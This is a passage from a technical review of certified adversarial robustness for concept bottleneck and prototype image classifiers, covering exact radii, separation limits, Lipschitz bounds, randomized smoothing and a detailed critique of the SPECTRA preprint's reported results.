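Ensembles of stumps avoid the problem of contradictory leaves because each stump uses only one concept. Under an L-infinity limit, each concept score can change by up to r regardless of the others, so one can group the stumps by concept, find each group's lowest total contribution within r, and add these to get the exact worst margin. An L1 or L2 limit is harder to handle because changing one score leaves less room to change the others.

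The same reasoning applies to any additive model, in which a class's score is the sum of one curve per concept. In neural additive models each curve is a small neural network, so exact verification minimizes many one-input functions instead of one function with many inputs. If a term combines two or more concepts, those concepts can't be minimized separately. Recent work with formal guarantees for these models, including *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), is about proving explanations, not computing robust radii.

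### Prototypes

A nearest-prototype classifier stores one or more examples for each class and predicts the class of the closest one. A change of size r can lengthen the distance to the closest prototype of the predicted class by at most r and shorten the distance to a rival's prototype by at most r. The label is therefore safe for any change smaller than

(distance to the nearest rival prototype − distance to the nearest prototype of the predicted class) ÷ 2.

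The proof needs only the triangle inequality, so it works for many kinds of distance, provided the same distance measures the attack.

For Euclidean distance there is a sharper bound. The points equally far from two prototypes form a flat boundary, so the distance to it has a formula:

(d₂² − d₁²) ÷ (2 × dual norm of the difference between the prototypes),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the prototypes of the predicted class and the rival. Suppose species A has the prototype (1, 1, 0) and species B has (0, 1, 1). For the scores (0.95, 0.80, 0.10), the first bound gives an L2 radius of 0.55 and the second gives the exact value, 0.60.

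Prototypes suit the bird dataset when all images of a species have the same annotated concepts. With one prototype at each species' concept vector, the L2 radius at each vector is half the distance to the nearest other species. For two species that are each other's nearest neighbours, these radii therefore reach the previous section's limit for any head. But predicted scores usually fall between these vectors and have smaller radii.

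With several prototypes per class, Voráček and Hein find the exact L2 radius by solving a quadratic program for each rival prototype that simpler bounds can't rule out. On MNIST, with 4,000 prototypes, this took about half a second per image. They also proved that finding the exact radius is NP-hard if the classifier compares inputs by L-infinity distance, whichever of the three norms limits the attack.

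The MNIST results use raw pixel values between 0 and 1. The table compares the paper's model with an earlier prototype model (GLVQ), a classifier that uses every training image as a prototype, and several neural networks.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust at L2 1.5 | Robust at L2 1.58 | Robust at L2 2 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% | Exact |
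| GLVQ prototypes | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% | Exact |
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% | Exact |
| Network with a bounded Lipschitz constant | 97.0% | – | 62.8% | – | Lower bound |
| Randomized smoothing, less noise | 98.7% | 81.8% | – | 0% | Probabilistic lower bound |
| Randomized smoothing, more noise | 93.7% | 62.7% | – | 44.9% | Probabilistic lower bound |

Much of the progress comes from the better calculation. The original GLVQ work used the half-difference bound and certified 34.4% of images at a radius of 1.58, but the exact figure for the same model is 67.1%.

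MNIST digits are centred and nearly black and white, so comparing them pixel by pixel works well. On CIFAR-10, a GLVQ model that compared raw pixels classified only 48.6% of images correctly without an attack. Voráček and Hein therefore switched to LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that compares the features a fixed neural network computes from two images. Accuracy rose to 80.3%, and certified accuracy in LPIPS distance was 40.5%.

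That guarantee covers every image within the certified LPIPS distance, but a tiny change to the pixels can exceed this distance. When Voráček and Hein attacked the pixels directly, accuracy fell to 49% for changes of 1/255 per pixel, 2% for 4/255 and 0% for 8/255.

Other prototype models differ in whether their guarantees cover the raw input. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, prove robustness bounds for a shallow version of their model, which compares raw inputs, and not for the deep version. Their model gives each stored pattern, or component, a detection score d between 0 and 1. A class's score is the sum over components of

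b × (r × d + (1 − r) × (1 − d)),

where r is the probability that the class requires the component and b is the component's weight for that class. This is linear in d, so the formula for linear heads gives the exact radius in detection scores, even in the deep version. What the deep version lacks is a bound on how far a change to the image can move those scores.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) also uses distances between network features, but it tries to limit the effect of adversarial examples among the stored images. For each class, it takes the distances from the test image to the stored images, discards the M largest and M smallest, and averages the rest. If an attacker has altered at most M of the stored images, every remaining distance lies between the distances to two unaltered images.

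Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, try to extend the prototype bound to pixels. During training they add random noise to each image and penalise the network if the distance between the feature vectors of the original and noisy images is more than 0.032 times the distance between the images. If this limit held everywhere around an image, dividing its radius in feature space by 0.032 would give a valid radius in pixel space. But at the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded the limit, so Khan and colleagues describe their classifiers' robustness as "empirical rather than certified".

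On MNIST, under a standard gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2, the model trained with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy, while the models trained without it fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, a different attack searched for the smallest L2 change that would succeed, and the average change it needed was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

Khan and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to the prototype head, which they say has a built-in margin that a linear head lacks. However, they use one prototype per class and Euclidean distance, which makes their prototype head a linear head. The squared distances to two prototypes differ by a linear function of the features, so in the example above, the head predicts A whenever the black-wing score is higher than the red-wing score. The prototype and linear heads in their experiments can differ only in their weights and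 constants, and both have an exact radius in feature space. Comparing those radii would show whether examples lie further from the decision boundaries of the prototype head than from those of the linear head. The attacks alone can't show this, because Khan and colleagues used a different loss function to attack each type of head, and one loss may have produced weaker attacks.

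## Can training push the decision boundary further away in concept space?

Training can move a head's decision boundary away from the concept vectors it separates, but only until the boundary lies halfway between them. Beyond that point, a larger radius for one species means a smaller one for another. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA (Semantic Perturbation-based Concept Training for Robustness against Attacks), trains a concept bottleneck model so that attacks on its concept scores must be larger to succeed. The largest improvements Sridhar reports are far larger than this limit allows.

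### SPECTRA's training and results

SPECTRA adds a stability loss to the usual training objective. Sridhar computes this loss from the closed-form attack on the linear head, so it is high when a small change to the concept scores would change the predicted species. The parameter λ sets the weight of the stability loss relative to the other training losses, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary CBM.

In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Sridhar tests SPECTRA on 15 of the CUB species with all 312 attributes, using ResNet-18, a small standard image network. Sridhar measures robustness by the L2 norm of the smallest attack and by an "attackability score", which is 1 divided by that norm (with a tiny constant added to the norm to avoid dividing by zero). An attackability of 2 means that a change of 0.5 can change the label.

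| Strength λ | Norm of the smallest attack | Attackability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 2.196 | 72.2% |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 1.736 | 77.3% |
| 0.075 | 0.84 | 1.189 | 73.3% |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.507 | 70.7% |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 0.070 | 70.2% |
| 0.092 | 236.07 | 0.004 | 60.2% |
| 0.100 | 4,249.58 | 0.000 | 61.6% |
| 0.300 | 49,129,937 | 0.000 | 54.9% |
| 1.000 | 36,764,692 | 0.000 | 46.0% |

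Sridhar calls the jump between λ = 0.079 and 0.083 a phase transition and recommends λ = 0.083. Sridhar claims in the abstract that SPECTRA raises the norm from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but no single setting did both. The norm of 4,249 comes from λ = 0.100, where accuracy was 10.6 percentage points below the baseline. The 2.2% figure matches λ = 0.083, where the norm was 14.30.

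Each norm in the table is the reciprocal of the attackability next to it, up to rounding, so the two robustness columns contain the same information. This relationship holds by definition for a single image, but not usually for averages. If two images have norms of 1 and 3, their average norm is 2 and their average attackability is 0.67, whose reciprocal is 1.5. Sridhar therefore probably computed one column from the other. The reciprocal of an average attackability never exceeds the average norm, so the true average norms are at least as large as those in the table.

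Sridhar also describes the norm as the amount of computation the attack requires, and concludes that SPECTRA makes attacks computationally infeasible. But the closed-form attack takes the same computation whether its norm is 0.46 or 4,249. A large norm stops an attacker only if the attacker cannot produce the scores it requires.

### How far apart the concepts are

Suppose a head correctly classifies two concept vectors that belong to different species. If their robust radii added up to more than the distance between them, some point on the line connecting them would lie within both radii, and the head would have to give that point both labels. The radii can therefore add up to at most the distance. For yes-or-no concept vectors that differ in h concepts, the L2 distance is √h, so

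radius of the first + radius of the second ≤ √h.

This holds for any head and any training method. It also holds for L1, where the distance is h, and for L-infinity, where the distance is 1.

Species A at (1, 1, 0) and species B at (0, 1, 1), for example, differ in two concepts and are 1.41 apart. The head from the earlier example, with the margin 2c1 + c2 − 1.5c3 − 0.8, has an L2 radius of 0.82 at A and 0.48 at B. Training could improve on this by finding the margin c1 − c3, which puts the boundary halfway between the species and gives both a radius of 0.71, the most any head can give both at once.

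A similar argument works for concept flips. If a head certifies k flips around both vectors, no vector can be within k flips of both, so h must be at least 2k + 1. The largest number of flips that any head can certify for both is therefore (h − 1)/2, rounded down. For A and B this is zero, because adding a red wing to A produces a vector that is one flip from both.

The same formula gives the number of errors an error-correcting code can fix. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* applies it to classifiers by giving each class a string of bits and training a separate predictor for each bit. A 15-bit code for the ten digits, in which any two strings differ in at least seven places, can correct three wrong bits. The paper also notes that strings made of meaningful features tend to have a very low minimum distance. In its example, the strings for 4 and 5 differ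 in only one place. The concepts in a CBM are also chosen to be meaningful to people, and similar species may differ in only a few. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses the same formula to define the radius of a set of attributes.

For the bird dataset, h depends on which labels one uses. Saralajew and colleagues note that the majority-vote labels give every species a unique concept vector, which guarantees only that h is at least 1. The disagreement they found between these labels and the annotations of individual images amounts to about 20 of the 112 concepts per image. A head can certify 20 flips around two species only if the species differ in at least 41 concepts. So the ordinary disagreement between an image's annotations and its species' labels may well exceed any change a head could certify for similar species.

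Using all 312 attributes, including the 200 that Koh and colleagues removed, increases the distance between two species by at most 18 attributes on average. After majority voting, each removed attribute is present in fewer than ten of the 200 species. A species therefore has at most nine of them on average, and two species together have at most 18.

The distance between classes limits robustness less in pixel space. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, after three of the 73,257 images were removed, the smallest such distance was 0.094, about three times the usual attack size of 0.031. There is therefore a classifier that is robust to such attacks on these images, even if training has not found it.

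### A lower limit for linear heads

A linear head may be unable to reach the separation limit. Fawzi and colleagues proved an early upper limit on robustness for a broad family of two-class classifiers whose output at a point bounds the point's distance to the decision boundary. They showed that the average radius can be large only if the classifier's average outputs for the two classes are far apart or if it makes many mistakes. The limit must allow for mistakes because a classifier that ignores its input is perfectly robust.

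For a linear classifier, the limit on the average radius depends on the distance between the two class averages. In a test with handwritten fours and fives, this limit was 0.14 for an error-free linear classifier, while a more flexible classifier reached an average radius of about 0.32. The 0.32 figure comes from a search for small attacks, so the true average could be lower.

The majority-vote labels remove this disadvantage for any two species, because they give every image of a species the same concept vector, which is therefore also the class average. Predicted scores vary from image to image, so two species can have similar averages even when their individual images are easy to tell apart. A linear head will then have small radii.

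### Norms too large to be distances

Two sets of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can be at most 17.7 apart. If even one image had a true radius larger than that, no change to its scores could change its label. The model would then assign the same species to every photograph, and with similar numbers of photographs for each of the 15 species, its accuracy would be about 7%.

At λ = 0.100 Sridhar's model was right 61.6% of the time, so its norm of 4,249 cannot be an average distance to the decision boundary. The norms of 236, 37 million and 49 million cannot be average distances either.

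The norm of 14.30 at the recommended setting is below 17.7 but still too large. The separation limit also applies to wrong predictions, so the radii of any two images with different predicted species add up to at most 17.7. With an accuracy of 70.2% on 15 species of similar size, no species can account for more than about 37% of the predictions. Because this is less than half, one can pair the images so that each pair has two different predicted species. The average radius is therefore at most 8.8.

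If the model predicts all 15 species equally often, the limit is lower still. Each concept can separate at most 56 of the 105 pairs of species, by being present in seven species and absent in eight. Pairs then differ in at most 166 concepts on average, and their average distance is at most 12.9, so the average radius is at most 6.45. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 instead of only yes-or-no values doesn't raise this limit.

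Sridhar averages the norm only over successful attacks, which could leave out many images. But an average of 14.30 would require at least 80% of the successful attacks to start from images with the same predicted species.

The norms up to λ = 0.079 could be real distances. Two species need to differ in only 16 attributes to have radii of 1.97 each. SPECTRA may therefore have increased the radius about fourfold, from 0.46 to 1.97, while reducing accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. That would be a useful improvement, although much smaller than the one in the abstract.

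### How the formula could produce such numbers

One possible cause is the small constant, or slack, that Sridhar adds to the closed-form attack to break the tie at the boundary. For a single rival, the formula gives a norm of

(margin + slack) ÷ L2 length of the difference in weights.

Scaling down all the weights and constants in the head leaves the true radius unchanged. But the slack does not shrink with them, so the formula's norm grows without limit. For the running example, with a margin of 1.75 and an illustrative slack of 0.01:

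| Weights and constants multiplied by | True radius | Norm from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.65 | 3,715 |

Training could therefore reduce the stability loss by shrinking the head, without moving the boundary. Accuracy could stay well above chance, since it depends only on which species has the highest total. Shrinking the head would raise the classification loss, because it makes the predicted probabilities nearly equal. A strong enough stability loss could outweigh that increase, which would fit the sudden jump near λ = 0.08.

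Confirming this explanation would require examining the code, and there are at least two other possible explanations. First, Sridhar's default attack uses the pseudoinverse, which makes all 15 species tie, and the point where they tie may be much further away than the nearest boundary. Second, the head may receive unbounded scores, although the paper assumes they lie between 0 and 1. The limit of 17.7 would then not apply, but the network could increase every distance just by multiplying all its scores by a large number.

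A simple test would be to apply each reported attack at half its length. The shorter attack must fail if the reported norm is the true distance to the boundary, but it will succeed if most of the norm is slack.

### The exponential guarantee

Sridhar also claims an exponential robustness guarantee for SPECTRA. The inequality converts a trained model's stability loss into a bound on the size of the smallest attack. But the stability loss depends on the size of the smallest attack, so the bound only restates how well training went. Similarly, an average attackability of 0.070 implies that the average norm is at least 14.3, but this doesn't explain why the attackability is 0.070 or tell us whether another training run would achieve it.

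A predictive guarantee would use something known before training, such as λ, the number of images or the distances between species, to prove that the trained model will have a certain radius. Sridhar's results also don't suggest a simple exponential relationship between the norm and λ. The norm rose only from 0.46 to 1.97 as λ went from 0 to 0.079, then increased more than 2,000-fold by λ = 0.100, and was lower at λ = 1.000 than at λ = 0.300. If slack inflated these norms, the inequality would also bound the wrong quantity.

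### An experiment that would show a real gain

To show that SPECTRA moves the boundary, one would first recompute the exact radius of every test image, taking the minimum over all rival classes and keeping the scores between 0 and 1. Hein and Andriushchenko's algorithm does this for a linear head. One would then report certified accuracy at a range of radii. Because the radii would be exact, this would be the true share of predictions that are correct and robust, not just a lower bound. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls this share "astuteness". A few enormous values can't inflate it, as they can an average norm, and a model that always predicts the same species scores badly on it.

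The comparison should include a maximum-margin head, such as a linear support vector machine, trained on the same concept scores. This is a natural baseline because it maximises the smallest distance between the training points and the boundary. If SPECTRA does no better than this baseline when both use the same fixed concept predictor, its special loss has no advantage for training the head.

If SPECTRA also retrains the concept predictor, it can increase the radii by moving the scores of different species further apart. This could be a real gain, but the concept scores could also end up encoding the species instead of the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues found that training concepts and species labels jointly put more information about the species into the concept scores and reduced concept accuracy. The experiment should therefore report concept accuracy, preferably measured against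 the annotations of individual images.

Measuring the radii on new images is important because robustness can take more data to learn than accuracy. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) studied two-class problems that some linear classifier solves perfectly, with every example at least r from its boundary. They constructed cases in which the ordinary error of a maximum-margin classifier falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. But the share of new examples that are misclassified or have a radius below r falls no faster than d/n for any learning method, where d is the number of inputs. Fifteen CUB species have roughly 900 photographs in total, which is not many for 312 attributes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that the dependence on d disappears if the classes are further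 apart than r requires.

The choice of species matters too. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared variants of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that when classes were closer together, accuracy under attack could drop significantly while ordinary accuracy stayed similar. A method tested on 15 species that look very different might therefore do much worse on 15 kinds of sparrow. Repeating the experiment with several random sets of species, and several training runs for each, would show how much of the gain depends on which species are chosen.

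One can also compute the best result that any classifier could achieve on the same data. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, draw a neighbourhood around each example, containing everything the attacker could turn it into, and record which examples from different classes have overlapping neighbourhoods. No classifier can always classify two such examples correctly under attack, because the attacker can turn both into the same input. A linear program uses these conflicts to compute the lowest possible error under attack, even for classifiers that choose labels at random.

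This calculation can take a great deal of computing power for large image datasets, but the majority-vote labels give only 15 distinct concept vectors, one per species, so there are at most 32,767 groups of species to check for overlap. When Dai and colleagues compared adversarially trained image classifiers with the best possible ones, the gap was much larger with many classes than with two. The same comparison for SPECTRA would show how much room for improvement remains at each radius.

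## Can a bound on the concepts be turned into a bound on the image?

A bound on the concepts gives a bound on the image if one knows the concept predictor's Lipschitz constant, L. Suppose the head has an L2 radius of R at an image's concept scores. A pixel change smaller than R/L, also measured in L2, moves the scores by less than L × R/L = R, so the label stays the same. Therefore

pixel radius ≥ concept radius ÷ L.

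In the running example, species A's margin over species B is 2c1 + c2 − 1.5c3 − 0.8, and the image's scores are 0.95 for black wing, 0.80 for hooked beak and 0.10 for red wing. The concept radius is 0.65 in L2. The pixel radius is therefore at least 0.65 if L is 1, and at least 0.0065 if L is 100.

The true pixel radius can be much larger than this bound, because L is set by the direction that the concept predictor stretches most, and the head's output may not depend on that direction. For example, an image might have two pixels, x1 and x2, and two concept scores, 10x1 and 0.1x2, so that L is 10. If the head's margin is 1 minus the second score, and both pixels start at 0, the concept radius is 1 and the formula guarantees a pixel radius of 0.1. The true pixel radius is 10, because x2 has to rise to 10 before the margin reaches zero.

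### A larger concept radius can mean a smaller pixel radius

Sridhar proves the inequality above and then claims a stronger "monotonic robustness transfer" theorem about two changes to the concept scores and the smallest pixel change that produces each. According to the theorem, the larger concept change always needs the larger pixel change, and the gap between the pixel changes is at least 1/L times the gap between the concept changes. Sridhar concludes that making attacks harder in concept space provably makes them harder in pixel space.

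The two-pixel example disproves this. Raising the second score by 0.1 takes a pixel change of 1, while raising the first score by 0.2 takes a pixel change of only 0.02. Under the theorem, the larger concept change should take a pixel change at least 0.01 larger, but it takes one 0.98 smaller. Sridhar's one extra assumption is that the concept predictor's Jacobian, its matrix of slopes, has full rank, which is true everywhere in this example.

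The error is subtracting one lower bound from another. The valid inequality implies that the two concept changes require image changes of at least 0.01 and 0.02, and the true minimum sizes satisfy it. But the first true size is a hundred times its lower bound, so the difference between the lower bounds doesn't limit the difference between the true sizes.

A defence could increase the concept radius while reducing the pixel radius. Suppose a head uses only the second score and has a concept radius of 0.1, which gives it a pixel radius of 1. If retraining produces a head that uses only the first score and has a concept radius of 0.2, the pixel radius falls to 0.02. So even the believable part of SPECTRA's improvement, from 0.46 to 1.97 in concept space, does not show that it is any more robust to image edits.

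Using concept radii to rank two heads by pixel radius also requires a lower bound on how strongly the predictor responds to pixel changes. Suppose every concept change of size s can be achieved with a pixel change of at most s/m. The pixel radius then lies between R/L and R/m, so a head is certain to have the larger pixel radius only if its concept radius is more than L/m times the other's. In the two-pixel example, L/m is 100. SPECTRA also retrains the concept predictor, which may change L, and Sridhar does not measure L.

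### Why ordinary networks have a large L

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, and for most activation functions, including ReLU, it is 1. The product grows quickly with depth. If each of 18 layers could double a distance, the product would be 2¹⁸ = 262,144, and the concept radius of 0.65 would guarantee a pixel radius of 0.0000025.

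The product overestimates the constant because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose a second layer follows the two-pixel map and multiplies the first score by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers return the original pixels, so their true constant is 1. More accurate methods consider the layers jointly. These often rely on semidefinite programs that cover the whole network and scale poorly, according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025).

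Calculating the Lipschitz constant exactly would not solve the problem, because the true constant is often large too. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image network, around one photograph from CIFAR-10. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero over an L2 change of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 146. For the same photograph, a network they built to have a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

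Such networks use layers that cannot increase distances. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. It shifts some features by one position to mix information between neighbouring parts of the image. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the rest unchanged. None of these steps can increase a distance, so the product of the constants is 1 and is no longer a large overestimate.

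Many pretrained image models are transformers, and their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so a constant exists for images, but it may be too large to give a useful bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Getting a useful L therefore generally requires training a special concept predictor rather than adding a head to a pretrained model.

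### Smoothing the concept scores

Without restricting the network, randomized smoothing limits how fast the concept scores can change as the image changes. It adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the concept predictor on the noisy image, and averages each score over many noisy copies. The averages change slowly because similar images produce largely the same noisy copies.

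For a given average, the score that an attacker can lower fastest is one that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary in pixel space and 0 on the other, with the attacker moving the image straight towards the 0 side. This worst case gives an exact limit. If a concept's smoothed score is p, a pixel change of L2 size r keeps it between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Equivalently, as Brau and colleagues put it, Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the network. The network can even be a transformer.

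These intervals lead to a certificate for the whole model. The head reads the smoothed scores, and each concept has an interval that depends on r. A linear head's margin is lowest at a corner of these intervals, where every concept that supports A is at its minimum and every concept that supports B is at its maximum. If the margin is positive at this corner, no pixel change of size r can change the label to B. Suppose the running example's scores are smoothed scores:

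| Pixel change (L2) | Black wing, at least | Hooked beak, at least | Red wing, at most | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.75 |
| 0.5σ | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 1.26 |
| σ | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 1.5σ | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.59 | −0.31 |

The worst-case margin reaches zero at 1.32σ, which is the certified pixel radius. The negative margin at 1.5σ doesn't mean an attack of this size exists. With more species, each rival has its own worst corner.

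Dividing the concept radius by a Lipschitz constant also gives a pixel radius here, but a smaller one. A smoothed score changes by at most 0.4/σ per unit of pixel change, so the L-infinity concept radius of 0.389 gives a pixel radius of 0.97σ. The intervals give a larger radius because they account for scores changing more slowly near 0 or 1 than near 0.5.

If the head takes yes-or-no concepts as input, one can round the smoothed scores at 0.5 and count how many concepts could flip. The hooked beak can flip once the pixel change reaches 0.84σ, the red wing at 1.28σ and the black wing at 1.64σ. Losing the hooked beak leaves a margin of 1.2, but adding a red wing as well lowers it to −0.3. The label is therefore guaranteed up to 1.28σ, but the explanation only up to 0.84σ.

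All these radii are multiples of σ, but raising σ doesn't always increase them, because the added noise also hides features that the predictor needs and pushes the smoothed scores towards uncertainty. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 cut a smoothed classifier's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 86.6% to 48.0%. Accuracy may fall even further for fine details such as a striped wing or a curved beak.

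### Sampling error

The smoothed scores have to be estimated from a finite sample of noise patterns. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of numbers between 0 and 1. With 10,000 noisy copies, all three estimated scores are within 0.021 of their true values with probability at least 0.999. The calculation then uses the unfavourable end of each range, such as 0.929 instead of 0.95 for black wing. This lowers the worst-case margin at 0.5σ from 1.26 to 1.10 and the certified radius from 1.32σ to 1.19σ.

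The failure probability has to cover all the concepts at once. One can divide it equally among them, because the chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. This union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, so the same noisy copies can be used for every concept. Sun and colleagues use the same argument to combine two smoothed models, one that sets the noise level for an image and one that classifies it. Going from three concepts to 112 raises the possible error per score only from 0.021 to 0.025.

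Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds on a single consumer graphics card to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies. Running the networks takes most of that time, so scoring many concepts on each copy should add little. With a known L, certifying an image takes a single pass through the network.

### Certifying the label directly

The interval certificate assumes that a single change to the pixels can push every concept to its worst value at once. This assumption is correct if only the average scores are known, because all three concepts might depend on the same direction in pixel space. It is sometimes realistic. For example, repainting a black wing red lowers one score and raises another. But lowering the beak score may require changing different pixels, and an attacker then has to divide a limited change between the wing and the beak.

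In the extreme case, each concept depends on its own separate set of pixels. The squared sizes of the three changes must then add up to at most r². The best attack on the running example puts most of the change into the black wing's pixels, and the certified radius rises from 1.32σ to about 2.2σ. Using this larger radius in practice would require proof that each concept's prediction depends only on pixels in that concept's region.

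Another option is to smooth the whole classifier and ignore the concepts. Each noisy copy passes through the concept predictor and the head, which produces one vote for a species. If A wins a share p of the votes against B, the standard smoothing certificate of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gives a certified radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose the concept predictor gives a yes-or-no answer on each noisy copy. The smoothed scores are then the proportions of copies with a black wing, a hooked beak and a red wing. The head votes for B only when at least two concepts differ from the pattern of black wing, hooked beak and no red wing. The number of votes for B therefore depends on how often concept errors coincide:

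| How the concept errors coincide | Votes for A | Direct radius | Interval radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as possible | 85% | 1.04σ | 1.32σ |
| Independently | 96.7% | 1.84σ | 1.32σ |
| Never | 100% | Limited only by sampling | 1.32σ |

(With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, sampling limits the direct radius to about 3.2σ even if every vote is for A. The other figures leave out sampling error.)

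Neither certificate always gives the larger radius, and they apply to slightly different models. The interval certificate applies to a model that averages the concept scores and then applies the head, while the direct certificate applies to one that runs the head on each copy and then takes a vote. If only the label matters, the direct certificate is simpler and will often give a larger radius. The interval certificate also bounds how far each concept score can move.

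### What current methods can certify

Results for ordinary image classifiers give a rough idea of what a certified concept predictor could achieve. The best recent smoothing results come from cleaning up each noisy copy of the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The classifier can then be an ordinary pretrained network, and the guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together are just another network. However, the denoiser can change the image in ways that mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore search for noise that makes the denoised images especially misleading and train the classifier on those images.

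The table gives certified accuracy in percent for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger images. The column headings are L2 radii for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset and model | No attack | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues, L = 1 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues, L = 1, larger model with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | – | – |
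| CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 75.2 | – | – | 62.8 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues, L = 1, trained for small radii | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues, L = 1, trained for large radii | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, Sun and colleagues, smoothing with a noise level chosen for each image | 74.0 | – | – | 60.6 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, fixed-noise baseline of Sun and colleagues | 74.4 | – | – | 64.4 | 52.4 |
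| ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 79 | – | – | 74 | 64 |

Smoothing certifies many more images than Lipschitz constraints at the larger radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, even the fixed-noise baseline certifies more than twice as many images as the Lipschitz-constrained network. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14, however, the largest Lipschitz-constrained network certifies more images than the smoothed model of Hedayatnia and colleagues classifies correctly without any attack.

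The highest ImageNet figures come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who certified only 100 images, so sampling error alone makes their 64% uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Sun and colleagues choose the noise level for each image and report large gains over an earlier method of the same kind, but their fixed-noise baseline does better at both radii in the table.

Some published figures are higher still. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The method passes the noise through a local linear approximation of the network. As with linearised heads, the approximation may be more robust than the network itself, so the result is a certificate only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

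The radii in the table are small. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, is an L2 change of 1.52. Nobody would notice this change, but an L2 certificate of 1.0 doesn't cover it. Sinha and colleagues' attacks on concept models limit how much each pixel can change, so L2 certificates of this size would offer little protection against them.

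A deterministic certificate can also be wrong because of how a computer calculates it. The usual way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed certifier approved 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Rounding can make a certificate wrong even when L is correct. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) showed that someone who controls a network's weights can make a formally verified certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images. This is possible because the certifier's proof assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers.

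### From classifiers to concept predictors

The same methods could certify a concept predictor. We could train a network like that of Hu and colleagues with an output for each concept, or put a denoiser in front of an existing concept predictor and smooth the scores. Having many outputs is not an obstacle in itself, since *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies Lipschitz constraints to DeepLabV3, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image.

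Zhang and colleagues smooth a concept bottleneck model, but only against changes inside their image generator, not in pixel space. Combining one of their certificates with a bound on the generator's Lipschitz constant wouldn't give a certificate in pixel space. That bound limits how much the image changes when the latent code does, but a pixel certificate also has to cover images that the generator cannot produce.

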